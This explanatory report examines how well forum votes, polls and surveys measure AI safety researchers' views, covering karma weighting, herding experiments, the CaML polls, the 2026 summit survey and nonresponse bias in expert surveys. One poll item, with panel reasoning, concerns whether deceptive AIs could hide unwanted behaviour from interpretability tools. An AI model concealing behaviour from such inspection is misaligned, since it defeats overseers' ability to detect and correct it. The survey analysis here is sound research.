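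## Forum posts, votes and polls

Vote scores on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum are a poor count of opinions, because the forums' developers designed voting to help readers find good writing. Votes might still reflect opinions that people are afraid to sign their names to, since other users can't see who voted. An AI company employee can upvote a post that calls for a slowdown with one click, whereas signing a conditional pledge could cost them months of pay.

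### What one vote is worth

LessWrong asks users to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. A click gives an ordinary vote, and holding the button down gives a strong one. Both kinds of vote count for more if the voter has more karma. The table uses weights from LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, and EA Forum's *Vote strength* lists the same ones. The two sites ran on the same code until recently, as the EA Forum's developers explain in *EA Forum update* (2026). The Alignment Forum shares LessWrong's user accounts.

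| Voter's karma | Ordinary vote | Strong vote | Share of voters who can cancel out all the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 | 11% |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 | 9% |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 | 6% |

The last column assumes that one side casts strong votes worth *w* points each and everyone else casts ordinary votes worth one point. That side wins if it makes up more than 1/(1 + *w*) of voters.

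Because strong votes from established users count for more, a comment's score can be negative when most voters approve of it, or positive when most disapprove. Suppose 20 users give a comment +1 each, and five users with between 1,000 and 2,500 karma strongly downvote it, for −6 each. Leaving aside the author's own automatic vote, the score is 20 − (5 × 6) = −10, although 80% of voters approved.

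In the discussion under LessWrong's *Vote strength* page, one user recalled that vote weights were partly meant to stop waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. But people earn karma by writing things that other users upvote, so the weights favour what existing users like. *Revisiting the karma system*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that the users with the most karma tend to be the most committed to the movement, which makes groupthink more likely. Its author had written fewer than a dozen top-level posts and already had a strong vote worth five points.

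Critics sometimes overstate the difference in voting power between forum users. In the comments on *Eliminate or adjust strong upvotes to improve the forum*, one user objected that insiders had up to 16 times the voting power of outsiders, though another had just pointed out that nobody on the EA Forum had 25,000 karma, so the strongest vote there was worth at most nine points.

The distortion also depends on how often people use strong votes. One LessWrong user looked back over six weeks of voting and found strong votes on at most 2% of comments, but said they often cast strong votes during controversies about the norms of the LessWrong and effective altruism communities. If other established users do this too, scores will differ most from a head count in the disputes that a funder would most like to understand.

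Weighted votes are also less anonymous than they look. If a comment's score drops by eight points moments after its author argues with a well-known user, the author can guess who downvoted it. LessWrong's moderators can also look up votes, though they say they rarely do.

### How score and age decide what people see

People can vote only on what they come across, and earlier votes partly decide that. According to *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW*, LessWrong has long ranked recent posts on its front page by a formula borrowed from the technology site Hacker News:

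*score* = *karma* / (*age* + *b*)ᵃ

The constants *a* and *b* set how fast posts sink. If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 2 hours, for example, a 22-hour-old post with 100 karma scores 0.85 and a one-hour-old post with 5 karma scores 0.96, so the newer post ranks higher. One strong downvote worth six points would take the newer post to −1 karma and push it far down the page, where few people would see it and vote it back up.

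Posts by established authors also start with higher scores, because the software strongly upvotes each new post on its author's behalf. A post by an author with 5,000 karma starts at 8, and a newcomer's starts at 1. With the same constants, the established author's post ranks as high after ten hours as the newcomer's does after one, if nobody else has voted on either.

LessWrong's team has adjusted this ranking in two ways. It began giving extra karma to posts on rationality and on how the world works when posts about AI seemed about to dominate the site. It also changed the default list for logged-in readers, so that half the posts come from the formula and half from a commercial recommendation engine that learns from clicks, reading and votes. The engine's first version raised the click rate on posts by 20–30%, but did so by showing people clickbait. Votes did not help correct this, because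 people voted on clickbait at least as much as on other posts.

The EA Forum also ranks posts by karma and age. *Follow and Filter Topics*, a 2022 post by its staff, explains that by default they cut the effective karma of posts about the effective altruism movement by 25% or 50%, depending on the reader. They believed such posts collect "artificially large amounts of karma" because everyone can understand them.

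Audience size can also distort comparisons of karma between topics in AI safety. A post's karma is roughly the number of people who read it, multiplied by the share who vote and by the average value of their votes, with downvotes counted as negative. If the average vote is worth 2 points, a post will reach 200 karma if 10,000 people read it and 1% vote, or if 1,000 people read it and 10% vote. Almost anyone on these forums can follow an argument about slowing AI down, but few can follow one about a new way to train a model. If a post on slowing AI down has five times as much karma as one on the training method, the gap may only reflect the size of the audience.

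On 28 July 2026 the EA Forum began an experiment with a home page of selected posts. Toby Tremlett's *The Featured Page* (2026) explains that staff pick most of them by hand, and that nearly all posts above 100 karma also qualify, except for announcements, community news and similar posts. Tremlett expected staff to add about six posts a week and readers' votes to add about two. An outsider who read only that page would mostly learn what the staff thought important.

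### Karma and agreement

Yudkowsky's 2022 post "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect disaster, and Christiano's partial rebuttal are both among the most upvoted posts in LessWrong's history. LessWrong's voting advice is to upvote what you want to see more of, so a reader can upvote both without contradiction.

The two totals do not show whether the same people upvoted both posts. Hundreds of readers may have upvoted both because they value a good argument, or readers may be deeply divided, with one camp upvoting Yudkowsky and another of similar size upvoting Christiano.

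LessWrong introduced agreement votes on comments in 2022, and the EA Forum followed about two months later. These votes do not change a comment's position or its author's karma. A comment can therefore have +8 karma and −9 agreement, which suggests that readers thought it worth making but wrong. Separating these two judgments makes the votes much more useful for studying opinion.

Agreement voting still has faults as a measure of opinion. When LessWrong introduced agreement votes, they had the same weights as ordinary and strong karma votes, and one user saw a single vote take a comment to −10 agreement. GreaterWrong, another site for reading LessWrong, avoids this problem by showing how many users agreed and how many disagreed. The EA Forum abolished strong agreement votes in 2023 but kept ordinary ones anonymous, as its staff explained in *Forum feature update*. Agreement scores there should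 therefore be closer to a head count.

Users may also fail to keep the two votes separate. When the system was new, one LessWrong user offered to bet that karma would still track agreement in most cases, and another saw no incentive to stop upvoting things they agreed with. Some people vote to move a comment's total towards the number they think it deserves, so they may press "disagree" on a comment they mildly agree with because its score seems too high.

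LessWrong at first offered agreement votes on comments but not on posts, so "AGI Ruin" itself had only a karma score. When there is no agreement button, people use karma votes to show whether they agree. An EA Forum user commenting on *Feedback requested*, a post about the design of reactions, thought that readers too often downvoted posts just to show disagreement. The user also considered it critical to keep some way of disagreeing anonymously.

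### Do early votes sway later ones?

A score is also a poor count of opinions if people copy each other. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether they do in an experiment that *Science* published in 2013. It ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments on a large, unnamed news discussion site. The researchers gave a false first vote to comments chosen at random, so any later difference in ratings had to come from that vote and not from the comments' quality.

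MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment* (2013) reports that a false upvote made the next person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it. If that person would normally have a 10% chance of upvoting, the false upvote would raise it to about 13%. Comments that received false upvotes ended up with ratings 25% higher on average.

A false downvote had a weaker effect. It led some people to add their own downvotes and others to upvote the comment to compensate, and the two reactions cancelled out in the long run (Taylor 2013, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*). Taylor and colleagues also checked whether a false upvote merely attracted people who upvote a lot. They found little sign of this and concluded that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

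An existing upvote influenced later votes on politics, business, and culture and society, but not on economics, information technology or general news. Arguments about AI strategy look more like politics, while many technical posts look more like information technology. If the pattern carries over, scores on technical posts are more trustworthy than scores on strategy posts.

A later experiment on Reddit found that downvotes can have a lasting negative effect on scores. For *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) took 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments, left about a third of each alone for comparison, and cast random votes on the rest. They checked the scores four days later and subtracted their own votes.

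| Random vote | Muchnik and colleagues: comments | Reddit: posts | Reddit: comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvote | Final rating 25% higher | Final score 11% higher | No clear change in the average |
| Downvote | No clear change in the average | Final score 5% lower | Final score 37% lower |

A likely reason for the difference is that the two sites ordered comments differently. As Glenski and Weninger point out, the site in the earlier experiment sorted comments only by time, so readers could still easily find a comment with a bad score and vote it back up. Reddit sorts by score and by default shows only the top 200 comments, so a comment that loses a point early may drop out of sight before anyone can correct its score. The exact percentages should be treated with some caution, because a few Reddit comments got enormous scores, which makes the averages unstable.

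On the AI safety forums, as on Reddit, score affects visibility, so an early downvote should be hard to undo. Weighted votes probably make this problem worse. Both experiments tested only single votes worth one point, but the first vote on a LessWrong comment may be worth −8. The effect of such a vote may not be eight times as large, since readers might recognise that the score came from one strong vote.

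Safety researchers also know one another, whereas on Reddit, more than 99.9% of comments replied to someone the commenter had never replied to before. On the AI safety forums, a reader may upvote a post because a friend wrote it or because its author sits on a grant committee. The forums show authors' names next to their posts, so a name can influence a reader before other people's votes do.

Gwern's *LW anchoring experiment* describes a small experiment on LessWrong. From February 2012, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer, and a few other regular authors tossed a coin each time they published a post. Depending on the result, they used a fake account to add a comment that began "Upvoted" or "Downvoted" and gave a generic reason, such as too much mathematics. The fake account didn't vote on the post.

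A month later, the eight posts with a favourable comment averaged 44 karma and the nine with a critical comment averaged 21. One very popular post accounted for much of the difference, and without it the average for posts with a favourable comment drops to 33. In a standard test, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in nine with the popular post included and one time in five without it. Gwern concluded that there may or may not have been an effect. With only 17 posts, an effect would have to be huge to show up clearly.

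Even if herding on these forums is as strong as in the 2013 experiment, a very high score still shows that many people valued the post. A 25% increase turns 40 karma into 50, but it can't make a post that people dislike one of the most popular in the site's history. Small differences between scores show almost nothing about which post people valued more, because herding alone could produce them.

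### Who is voting

A funder who treats forum votes as researchers' views also assumes that the voters are researchers. Nobody can check this from the scores, because opening a LessWrong account requires only a username, an email address and a password.

LessWrong's readership is much larger than the AI safety field. In January 2025 its emails of selected posts had more than 30,000 subscribers, and more than half of them usually opened each email. Even if all of the roughly 1,100 people who work on AI safety had subscribed, they would have made up less than 4% of the list. Many readers come for essays on reasoning or psychology.

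Voters are a small and unusual subset of readers. A developer of LessWrong's recommendation system wrote that voting is "overall rare", but didn't give a percentage. Safety researchers could be much more common among voters than among readers. If they made up 4% of readers and were five times as likely to vote as everyone else, they would cast about 17% of the votes. They might also have more karma than most, which would give their votes more weight. Most voters in this example would still have other jobs.

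Posting and commenting probably narrow the group further, since writing takes more effort than voting and attaches a username to the opinion. For example, the mathematics student who kept a list of disagreements with Yudkowsky private was a reader but would not appear in a count of writers.

The site's own user survey also reaches only part of its readership. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, reports more than 3,000 responses in 2016 and 558 in 2023. The number of responses depends partly on how widely people share the survey and how long it is, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the site was shrinking. But the lower count does mean that readers can't safely treat the 2023 respondents as representative of everyone who votes.

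The Alignment Forum comes closest to a vote among researchers. Its posts also appear automatically on LessWrong, where they carry two scores. Anyone with a LessWrong account can affect the ordinary score, but only people with voting rights on the Alignment Forum can affect the second. Their votes count toward both. A large gap between the scores would suggest that the specialists and the wider readership value different things. However, even the second score measures what voters want to see more of, and those voters chose to join a particular website.

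### The 2026 polls

A poll avoids some of these problems by asking directly whether people agree with a statement. According to *EA Forum update (June 2025)* (2025), forum polls have become common since the EA Forum let users create their own, a feature it promoted with a week of debates in April 2025. On LessWrong, *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* found that respondents tended to favour a global pause in AI development, immediately or soon. They also tended to think it acceptable to do safety work at an AI company and to pay for AI, but not to invest in AI. The respondents were users who chose to answer, not safety researchers in particular.

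The most ambitious attempt to compare forum users with researchers came from Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. Its first set of polls appeared on the EA Forum on 16 June 2026. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) asked, for example, whether aligning AI with humans would in practice avoid moral catastrophes for animals, and whether researchers undervalue giving AI specific values compared with keeping it under control.

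Another statement was that robust alignment requires some intervention during pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training. One commenter, Michael Dickens, expected no current approach to work, before or after pretraining. Jasmine Brazilek replied that this counted as disagreement with the statement. The view that work after pretraining would be enough also counted as disagreement, so an average would group some of the most pessimistic respondents with some of the most optimistic.

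The second set, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), followed on 30 July. This time a panel of researchers had answered first. The panel had 15 members according to CaML's forum announcement, but the later report lists 14. The panel included the blogger Scott Alexander, the philosopher Jeff Sebo of New York University and Tobias Baumann, who works on preventing extreme suffering in the future.

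The panel answered 14 questions, and forum users answered those and one more. CaML received 1,444 votes from users, or about 96 per question, and placed all answers on a scale from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). In the table, s-risks are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, and x-risks are existential risks.

| Statement | Forum users | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| The next dollar for AI work is better spent on s-risks than on x-risks | Average −1.2 | Average +1.2 |
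| AI s-risk research is making good progress and is on track | Average −2.0; 3 of 73 agreed | Also disagreed on average |
| Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from tools that examine their inner workings | 84% agreed | Average +0.4 |
| The AI safety community neglects non-human suffering | Most divided of all the users' answers | Split |
| Compassion should be one of the traits that alignment promotes | 89% agreed; average +2.4 | Not asked |

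The two groups differed most on whether s-risk work deserves priority, and they leaned in opposite directions. The panel was also more divided on this than on any other question, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. With 14 people, the margin of error is nearly two points either way. Even if they had been a random sample of researchers, the true average could have been anywhere from about −0.6 to +3.0, so the panel's answers aren't enough to show that researchers as a group lean towards s-risk work.

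The panellists were far from a random sample. Howie Lempel, a forum user, counted about five who seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or the sentience of digital minds, one who focused on astronomical suffering and at least one more with similar concerns, which together made up half the panel. He doubted that anyone would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on such subjects. CaML had mentioned the problem at the end of its report and agreed to state it at the top.

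This criticism matters most for the question about s-risk work, where the gap was largest. If the seven panellists Lempel had in mind averaged +3 and the other seven averaged −0.6, the whole panel would average +1.2, as it did, even though the second group leaned the same way as the forum's users. The difference between researchers and users might largely be a difference between people who work on suffering and people who don't.

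The panel also had no members who gave OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind as their employer. They worked independently or at Amazon, NVIDIA, the interpretability company Goodfire, a university and several small nonprofits. Some of the panel's caution about whether deceptive AI could hide from interpretability tools may reflect technical knowledge. One panellist thought the AI would succeed only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave it a lot of control over training. But an average of +0.4 from 14 people is also compatible with a clear lean towards agreement.

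The forum users who voted were also self-selected. People could vote only on the EA Forum, although CaML also advertised the polls on LessWrong and to readers of Alexander's blog. CaML, which promotes compassion, asked whether AI should be compassionate, and 89% of voters said yes. People who considered the subject a distraction may not have voted.

The two groups also answered under different conditions. The panel's members replied privately. CaML published their names, but showed their individual answers to some questions as unlabelled dots and quoted their reasons without attribution. Users voted on a public page, which showed a user's vote next to their username if they explained it. A difference between the groups could therefore come from what they knew, what they worked on or who could see their answers. CaML could have isolated the effect of who could see the answers by having half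 of each group answer anonymously.

Votes in the middle of the scale were also hard to interpret. One user, CountZero, voted neutral on the statement that AIs' care for some kinds of beings will spill over to others, and commented, "The hell does this even mean." CaML acknowledges that without a comment, it can't tell a vote like that from one by a well-informed person whose view is in the middle.

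## Who is asked in a survey and who answers

Forum polls count only the people who visit the page and vote. A survey team can choose whom to ask, but anyone missing from its sampling frame, the list it draws from, has no chance to answer.

Who is asked can change a survey's result more than tenfold. In a 2022 forecasting study, several groups estimated the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues report that the median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk. AI experts fell in between, at 3%. The gap between superforecasters and risk specialists is too wide to be due to chance.

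No professional body keeps a register of safety researchers, so every survey has to find them some other way. Lists of conference authors leave out people who publish only on blogs or inside their company. Staff lists of safety organisations leave out many university researchers. A form posted on LessWrong, like AE Studio's, misses anyone who never hears of it.

Some figures in circulation don't make clear which group they describe. A marketing agency reports that 82% of AI workers stay silent. "AI workers" could mean people who train frontier models or office staff who use a chatbot, and the 82% could be a share of everyone who answered or only of those who had a concern to raise. Unless both points are clarified, the figure is not evidence about safety researchers.

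### The summit survey of February 2026

Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, which the Centre for Effective Altruism ran in February 2026, gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. The middle half of the 59 published answers ran from 14% to 50%, nine people said 70% or more, and the mean was 34%.

Nobody in the summit data gave an answer below 5%, the AI authors' median in 2023. The least worried person at the summit therefore seems to have been about as worried as a typical AI author, although the summit's question covered all causes and the AI authors' question covered only AI.

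Respondents also rated whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various problems, from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". The clearest result was on AI-enabled human takeover, in which a group of people uses AI to seize power, perhaps permanently. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on it, and the average rating was +0.78. For misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend, the average was −0.14, which is surprising because these respondents mostly fear losing control of the future. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer.

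When two camps disagree, who is invited can determine whether the average is positive or negative. Suppose the camp with early dates averaged +0.4 and the camp with later dates averaged −0.6. If 46% of respondents belonged to the early camp, the overall average would be −0.14. If 70% did, it would be +0.10 without anyone having changed their mind, and the reported result would be that leaders wanted more work on misaligned AI.

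One critic, commenting on the published results, argued that the organisers had selected heavily for invitees who shared the outlook of one cluster of organisations, centred on two shared offices in Berkeley and Oxford. The critic thought this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The critic also objected to the reading list, saying that the organisers had given prominence to several widely read memos in which high-status people argued for more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and that attendees then reported in the survey that they wanted more of this work.

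In their reply, the organisers accepted that an event about existential risk selects for a certain outlook, that the agenda included talks on human takeover, and that some people answered the survey after reading the memos. But they had soon begun ranking memos by attendees' votes instead of their own choice. Memos arguing for more attention to this kind of risk then did very well, better than some the organisers had picked. The organisers also thought that many people had probably finished the survey before looking at the memos, and that many had considered these questions long before the event.

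This is a reasonable answer about the memos, though it would be better to check by comparing early answers with late ones, which the organisers could do because survey software normally records when each form arrives. It is a poor answer about the invitations, because the organisers had chosen whom to invite to vote on the memos. If the critic is right to guess that the cluster makes up 30% of the field, and 73% of the cluster wants more work on human takeover, the share in the whole field could be anywhere from 22% to 92%, depending on what the other 70% think.

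Another commenter listed five groups outside the cluster: people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study safety as a social and political problem, and people around Anthropic. An attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The commenter also thought the people at the summit were of too many different ranks for a survey of them to count as a survey of "leaders", and would have preferred to hear from the few sharpest critics in each group. Such a panel would be a good way to collect arguments, but it couldn't be used to estimate how common each view is.

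The 59 are only the respondents who agreed to share their answers publicly, so the published data leave out attendees who never answered and those who answered but refused publication. If the summit had 74 attendees, the share wanting more work on human takeover would be between 58% and 78%. With 118 attendees, it could be as low as 36% or as high as 86%. People with unusual opinions may have been more reluctant to have their answers published, since colleagues in such a small group could recognise a distinctive comment.

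### What silence can do to an average

Even with a perfect list, some people won't reply. The error this causes in an average is

*bias* = (1 − *response rate*) × (*respondents' mean* − *nonrespondents' mean*)

Suppose 40% of respondents favour a pause in AI development, but only 30% of nonrespondents do. The survey overstates support among everyone asked by 8.5 percentage points (0.85 × 10) if the response rate is 15%, but by only 2 points if it is 80%.

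A survey team rarely knows what its nonrespondents think, but their share of yes answers has to lie between 0 and 100%. This gives worst-case limits on the true share. If a fraction *r* of the people asked respond and a fraction *p* of those say yes, the true share lies between

*rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*)

The table shows these limits for a question to which 40% of respondents say yes. Three of the response rates come from real surveys of AI or safety researchers.

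| Response rate | Lowest possible true share | Highest possible true share |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (University College London, 2024) | 1.6% | 97.6% |
| 15% (AI Impacts, 2023) | 6% | 91% |
| 38% (Rob Bensinger, 2021) | 15% | 77% |
| 80% (hypothetical) | 32% | 52% |

Nonresponse is an even bigger problem for medians. When fewer than half of the people on a list respond, the true median could in principle be anywhere, depending on how the rest would have answered.

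These limits are almost always too wide, because they allow for every nonrespondent holding the same view. They are still useful because they show what can be concluded from the data alone. Anyone who wants a narrower range has to argue that nonrespondents resemble respondents.

A high response rate is only weak evidence that the people who answered a survey are representative of those who were asked. The survey methodologists Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva reviewed 59 studies in 2008 and found that a survey's response rate alone was a poor predictor of its nonresponse bias. Much of the variation in bias was between questions in the same survey, which had roughly the same response rate.

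A higher response rate doesn't necessarily make a survey more representative. Suppose 40% of a field is worried about AI, and worried people are twice as likely to answer a survey. If 20% of the worried and 10% of the rest respond, the overall response rate is 14%, and 57% of respondents are worried. If the survey team then sends reminders until both rates double, to 40% and 20%, the overall response rate rises to 28%, but 57% of respondents are still worried. The reminders reduce the margin of error but not the bias. To reduce the bias, the team has to bring the two groups' response rates closer together, which means attracting people who don't care about the subject.

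### How AI Impacts tried to reach people who weren't interested

AI Impacts designed its survey of AI authors largely around this problem. In 2023 it wrote individually to every author on its list whose contact details it could find, about 20,000 people, and 2,778 of them (about 15%) answered. Nearly all the questions in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated those from 2016 and 2022, so readers can compare the years.

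The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts offered respondents $50, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders. Reminders greatly increase the response rate, which in 2022 rose from 8–9% after the first invitations to about 17% after several more messages. The payments probably do more than the reminders to reduce bias, because $50 appeals to people with no opinion on human extinction as well as to those with strong ones.

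Recipients who opened the 2023 survey could look at three pages of questions before they had to answer one, and only the third page mentioned extinction. About 15% of those who looked left without answering anything. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. AI Impacts calculates that even if those who stopped partway had been the least worried, the median estimate would still have been 5%.

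The same defence is weaker for the 2022 survey because only 73% of respondents finished it, according to Grace and colleagues. If the other 27% were the least worried and all left before the extinction question, the median for everyone who started would be at about the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers.

The team also looked up demographic details of people who had not responded, to see which groups were underrepresented. Women were only about two-thirds as likely to respond as invitees in general, and the women who responded expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so even if their average risk estimate were five points lower than everyone else's, their lower response rate would raise the overall average by less than 0.2 points. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee,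 and they gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate pulled the overall average down.

### The critics and Katja Grace's reply

The 5% figure made headlines in January 2024 and quickly drew objections. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the survey "may have been biased toward an alarmist perspective". Katja Grace, who has led every round of the survey, answered this and other criticisms in the AI Impacts FAQ in 2025.

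Some of the criticisms rest on misreadings. AI Impacts had three versions of its question about extinction and randomly assigned one to each participant. The versions drew 1,321, 661 and 655 answers, which together account for 95% of participants. Critics who complained that few people answered were counting only one version, which drew about a quarter of respondents.

The 15% response rate is also about as high as AI Impacts could have expected. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect only about 10%. An ordinary response rate can still come with a large bias.

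The most serious criticism is that worried people were more eager to answer. Grace agrees that safety researchers probably were, and says a few of them wrote in to check that their colleagues had received invitations. But the data suggest that these researchers didn't produce the 5% median. Respondents also said how much they had previously thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median was also 5% among those who chose "very little" or "a little", which meant at most that the subject had come up in conversation a few times.

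It is a good test, because someone who has hardly thought about AI risk is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to raise the alarm about it, or to recognise Grace's name or know what AI Impacts does. But it leaves two doubts. First, people with little interest in AI risk who answered may still differ from equally uninterested people who ignored the email, since an invitation to discuss the future of AI might appeal most to people who expect that future to be dramatic, whether wonderful or terrible. Second, the answers may not mean much, because a person who can't remember thinking about a question before may give 5% as a polite way of saying "unlikely".

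Researchers who think such surveys do harm may also refuse to take part. In 2024 AI Impacts gave recipients a link to explain why they were declining. Only 12 people out of tens of thousands used it, and two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research, such as long-term risks drawing attention away from present problems. Grace thinks this motive could account for about 10% of refusals, but considers that unlikely.

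Even if 10% of nonrespondents were refusers, the result would change little. They would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them put the risk at zero and the remaining nonrespondents resembled the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the published answers, which AI Impacts says was still 5%. The people who were simply busy are a much larger group and could change the result, but there is no strong reason to think that busy AI researchers are unusually calm or frightened about the risk.

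Critics also pointed to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both pay for AI safety work. Grace replies that money for surveys like this is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please its funders. She adds that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 removing a bias and then reintroduce it to please the funders. This doesn't rule out subtler influences, such as on which subjects the team thought worth asking about. But Grace and colleagues published the questions and the anonymised data, so sceptics can look for such influences themselves.

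Grace concedes that some nonresponse bias is likely to remain. Researchers could measure it by offering a random group of invitees much more than $50. The published figures would be too high if the extra money brought in people who were much less worried, but readers would have more reason to trust those figures if the answers barely changed.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in June 2026 its FAQ still listed the results as "coming soon". The published results therefore predate most of the events that led researchers to speak out in 2026. The 5% figure comes from people who answered within a year of ChatGPT's release.

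### A bigger survey with fewer replies

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) received answers from over 90 countries, according to *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation. AI Impacts reports that 4% of those asked responded and that the sample was 53% larger than in its own 2023 survey.

The extra respondents reduce only chance error. On a question that divides people evenly, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points with 2,778 respondents and about 1.5 points with 4,250. But with a 4% response rate, the true figure for everyone invited depends almost entirely on what the other 96% think. For example, 3% of respondents named existential risk as their greatest worry. If 10% of the nonrespondents would have named it, the true figure would be 9.7%.

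AI Impacts also complains that O'Donovan and colleagues were not transparent about how they chose whom to invite, reported no attempt to measure or reduce nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, since many readers took the London results as a rebuttal of its own. O'Donovan and colleagues did explain that they built their list from people who had published papers, and covering so many countries is useful if opinion varies between them.

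If Groves and Peytcheva are right, a 15% response rate doesn't make one survey better than another with 4%. AI Impacts' stronger advantage is its checks, especially the test on people who had rarely thought about the subject. An invitation from a centre for responsible innovation might attract researchers who care about present-day harms, much as one from AI Impacts might attract those who worry about extinction. The London team could run a similar test by excluding respondents with a particular interest in the social effects of AI and checking whether the ranking of worries changed.

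### Asking safety researchers at their workplaces

Neither of these surveys would have singled out safety researchers even if everyone had replied. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed a group closer to them. He sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. He also asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and two university centres, in Oxford and Berkeley, to forward the survey to everyone there who did such research. He received 44 replies, a response rate of about 38%.

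In one question, respondents estimated how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted. The median answer was 30% and the mean was 40%. When the question gave too little technical safety research as the cause, the median was 20% and the mean was 30%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because they predate ChatGPT, but the differences between employers are more useful. On the question about AI not doing what people wanted, the five respondents who named MIRI as their employer averaged 80%, and those who named OpenAI averaged 21%. Nobody named DeepMind, and 17 people named no employer. When answers differ this much between employers, the overall average depends heavily on whose staff reply, so a survey team may want to weight answers by employer.

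Another team surveyed a partly overlapping set of organisations at about the same time and got 75 replies. Respondents put the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, including through misuse, at a median of 10% and a mean of 23%. These estimates were much lower than those in Bensinger's survey, although a question that broad should if anything have produced higher ones. Only one of the 43 respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with five of 27 in Bensinger's survey.

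MIRI's pessimists account for only part of the difference. Without its five known staff, Bensinger's mean would drop from 40% to about 35%, still well above 23%. Some of the 17 people who named no employer may have worked there too, and leaving out all 17 as well lowers the mean to 28%. The other team had invited more people from policy groups and fewer from AI companies, and its list of answers had many more options for low probabilities than for high ones. Bensinger also suspected that an online argument in which he had defended high estimates had influenced some people's answers.

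He had hoped to learn whether researchers were more worried than they let on in public. In the discussion that followed, another forum user ranked the survey's results about fourth highest among some 15 earlier estimates of AI risk, many of them by named individuals at the same organisations. One would expect this if pessimists preferred not to attach their names to alarming numbers. One respondent to an earlier survey recalled feeling uneasy about entering 65% where reputable colleagues would probably put 10%, even though, as far as the respondent remembered, the survey was anonymous.

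But three earlier anonymous surveys had produced lower figures than Bensinger's. Since all four were anonymous, fear of speaking openly can't explain the difference. An unusually worried set of respondents could explain it. The two explanations are hard to separate without asking the same people both anonymously and openly.

Bensinger also tested his 2017 prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see a greater than 10% chance of unsolved technical problems permanently ruining much of the future's value. On the closest survey question, 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave a probability above 10%. He took this as evidence against his prediction, but allowed that the field had changed in four years. With only 19 respondents, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points, so the survey was barely precise enough to distinguish 58% from 80%,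 even before considering the 73 people who never replied.

### "More than half" in November 2026

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The survey made the news after the summer's break-ins and September's calls for a slowdown. Sandle presents the result as a sign that unease about the pace of AI has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

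In 2023, 35% of AI authors already preferred slower progress, and few of them can have been campaigners. The more interesting claim is that this share has since risen to more than half. Whether the new survey supports that claim depends on who received it and who replied.

"AI researchers" could describe people sampled from a list of AI authors similar to the one from 2023, or from a list that included many people from safety organisations. In the first case, the two figures are roughly comparable, although preferring slower progress is not quite the same as wanting development slowed or stopped. In the second, the share would have been higher from the start.

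Suppose the lists were alike and nobody had changed their mind, so that 35% still wanted slower progress. If the events of 2026 had made those people twice as likely as everyone else to answer a survey about AI, they would have made up 52% of respondents. A headline reporting that more than half of the field wanted slower progress would then be wrong.

The survey could instead have understated support for a slowdown. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, some worried employees may have decided not to answer such surveys. If people who wanted a slowdown were half as likely as others to reply and made up 52% of respondents, their share of everyone asked would be 68%.

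The response rate would not show which of these is closest to the truth, since any of them could be true at the same rate. It would help more to know what the invitation said about the subject, whether respondents were paid, and how respondents who had thought little about AI risk answered. If more than half of that group also wanted to slow or stop development, Sandle's reading would be hard to dismiss.

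## How the wording of a question changes the answer

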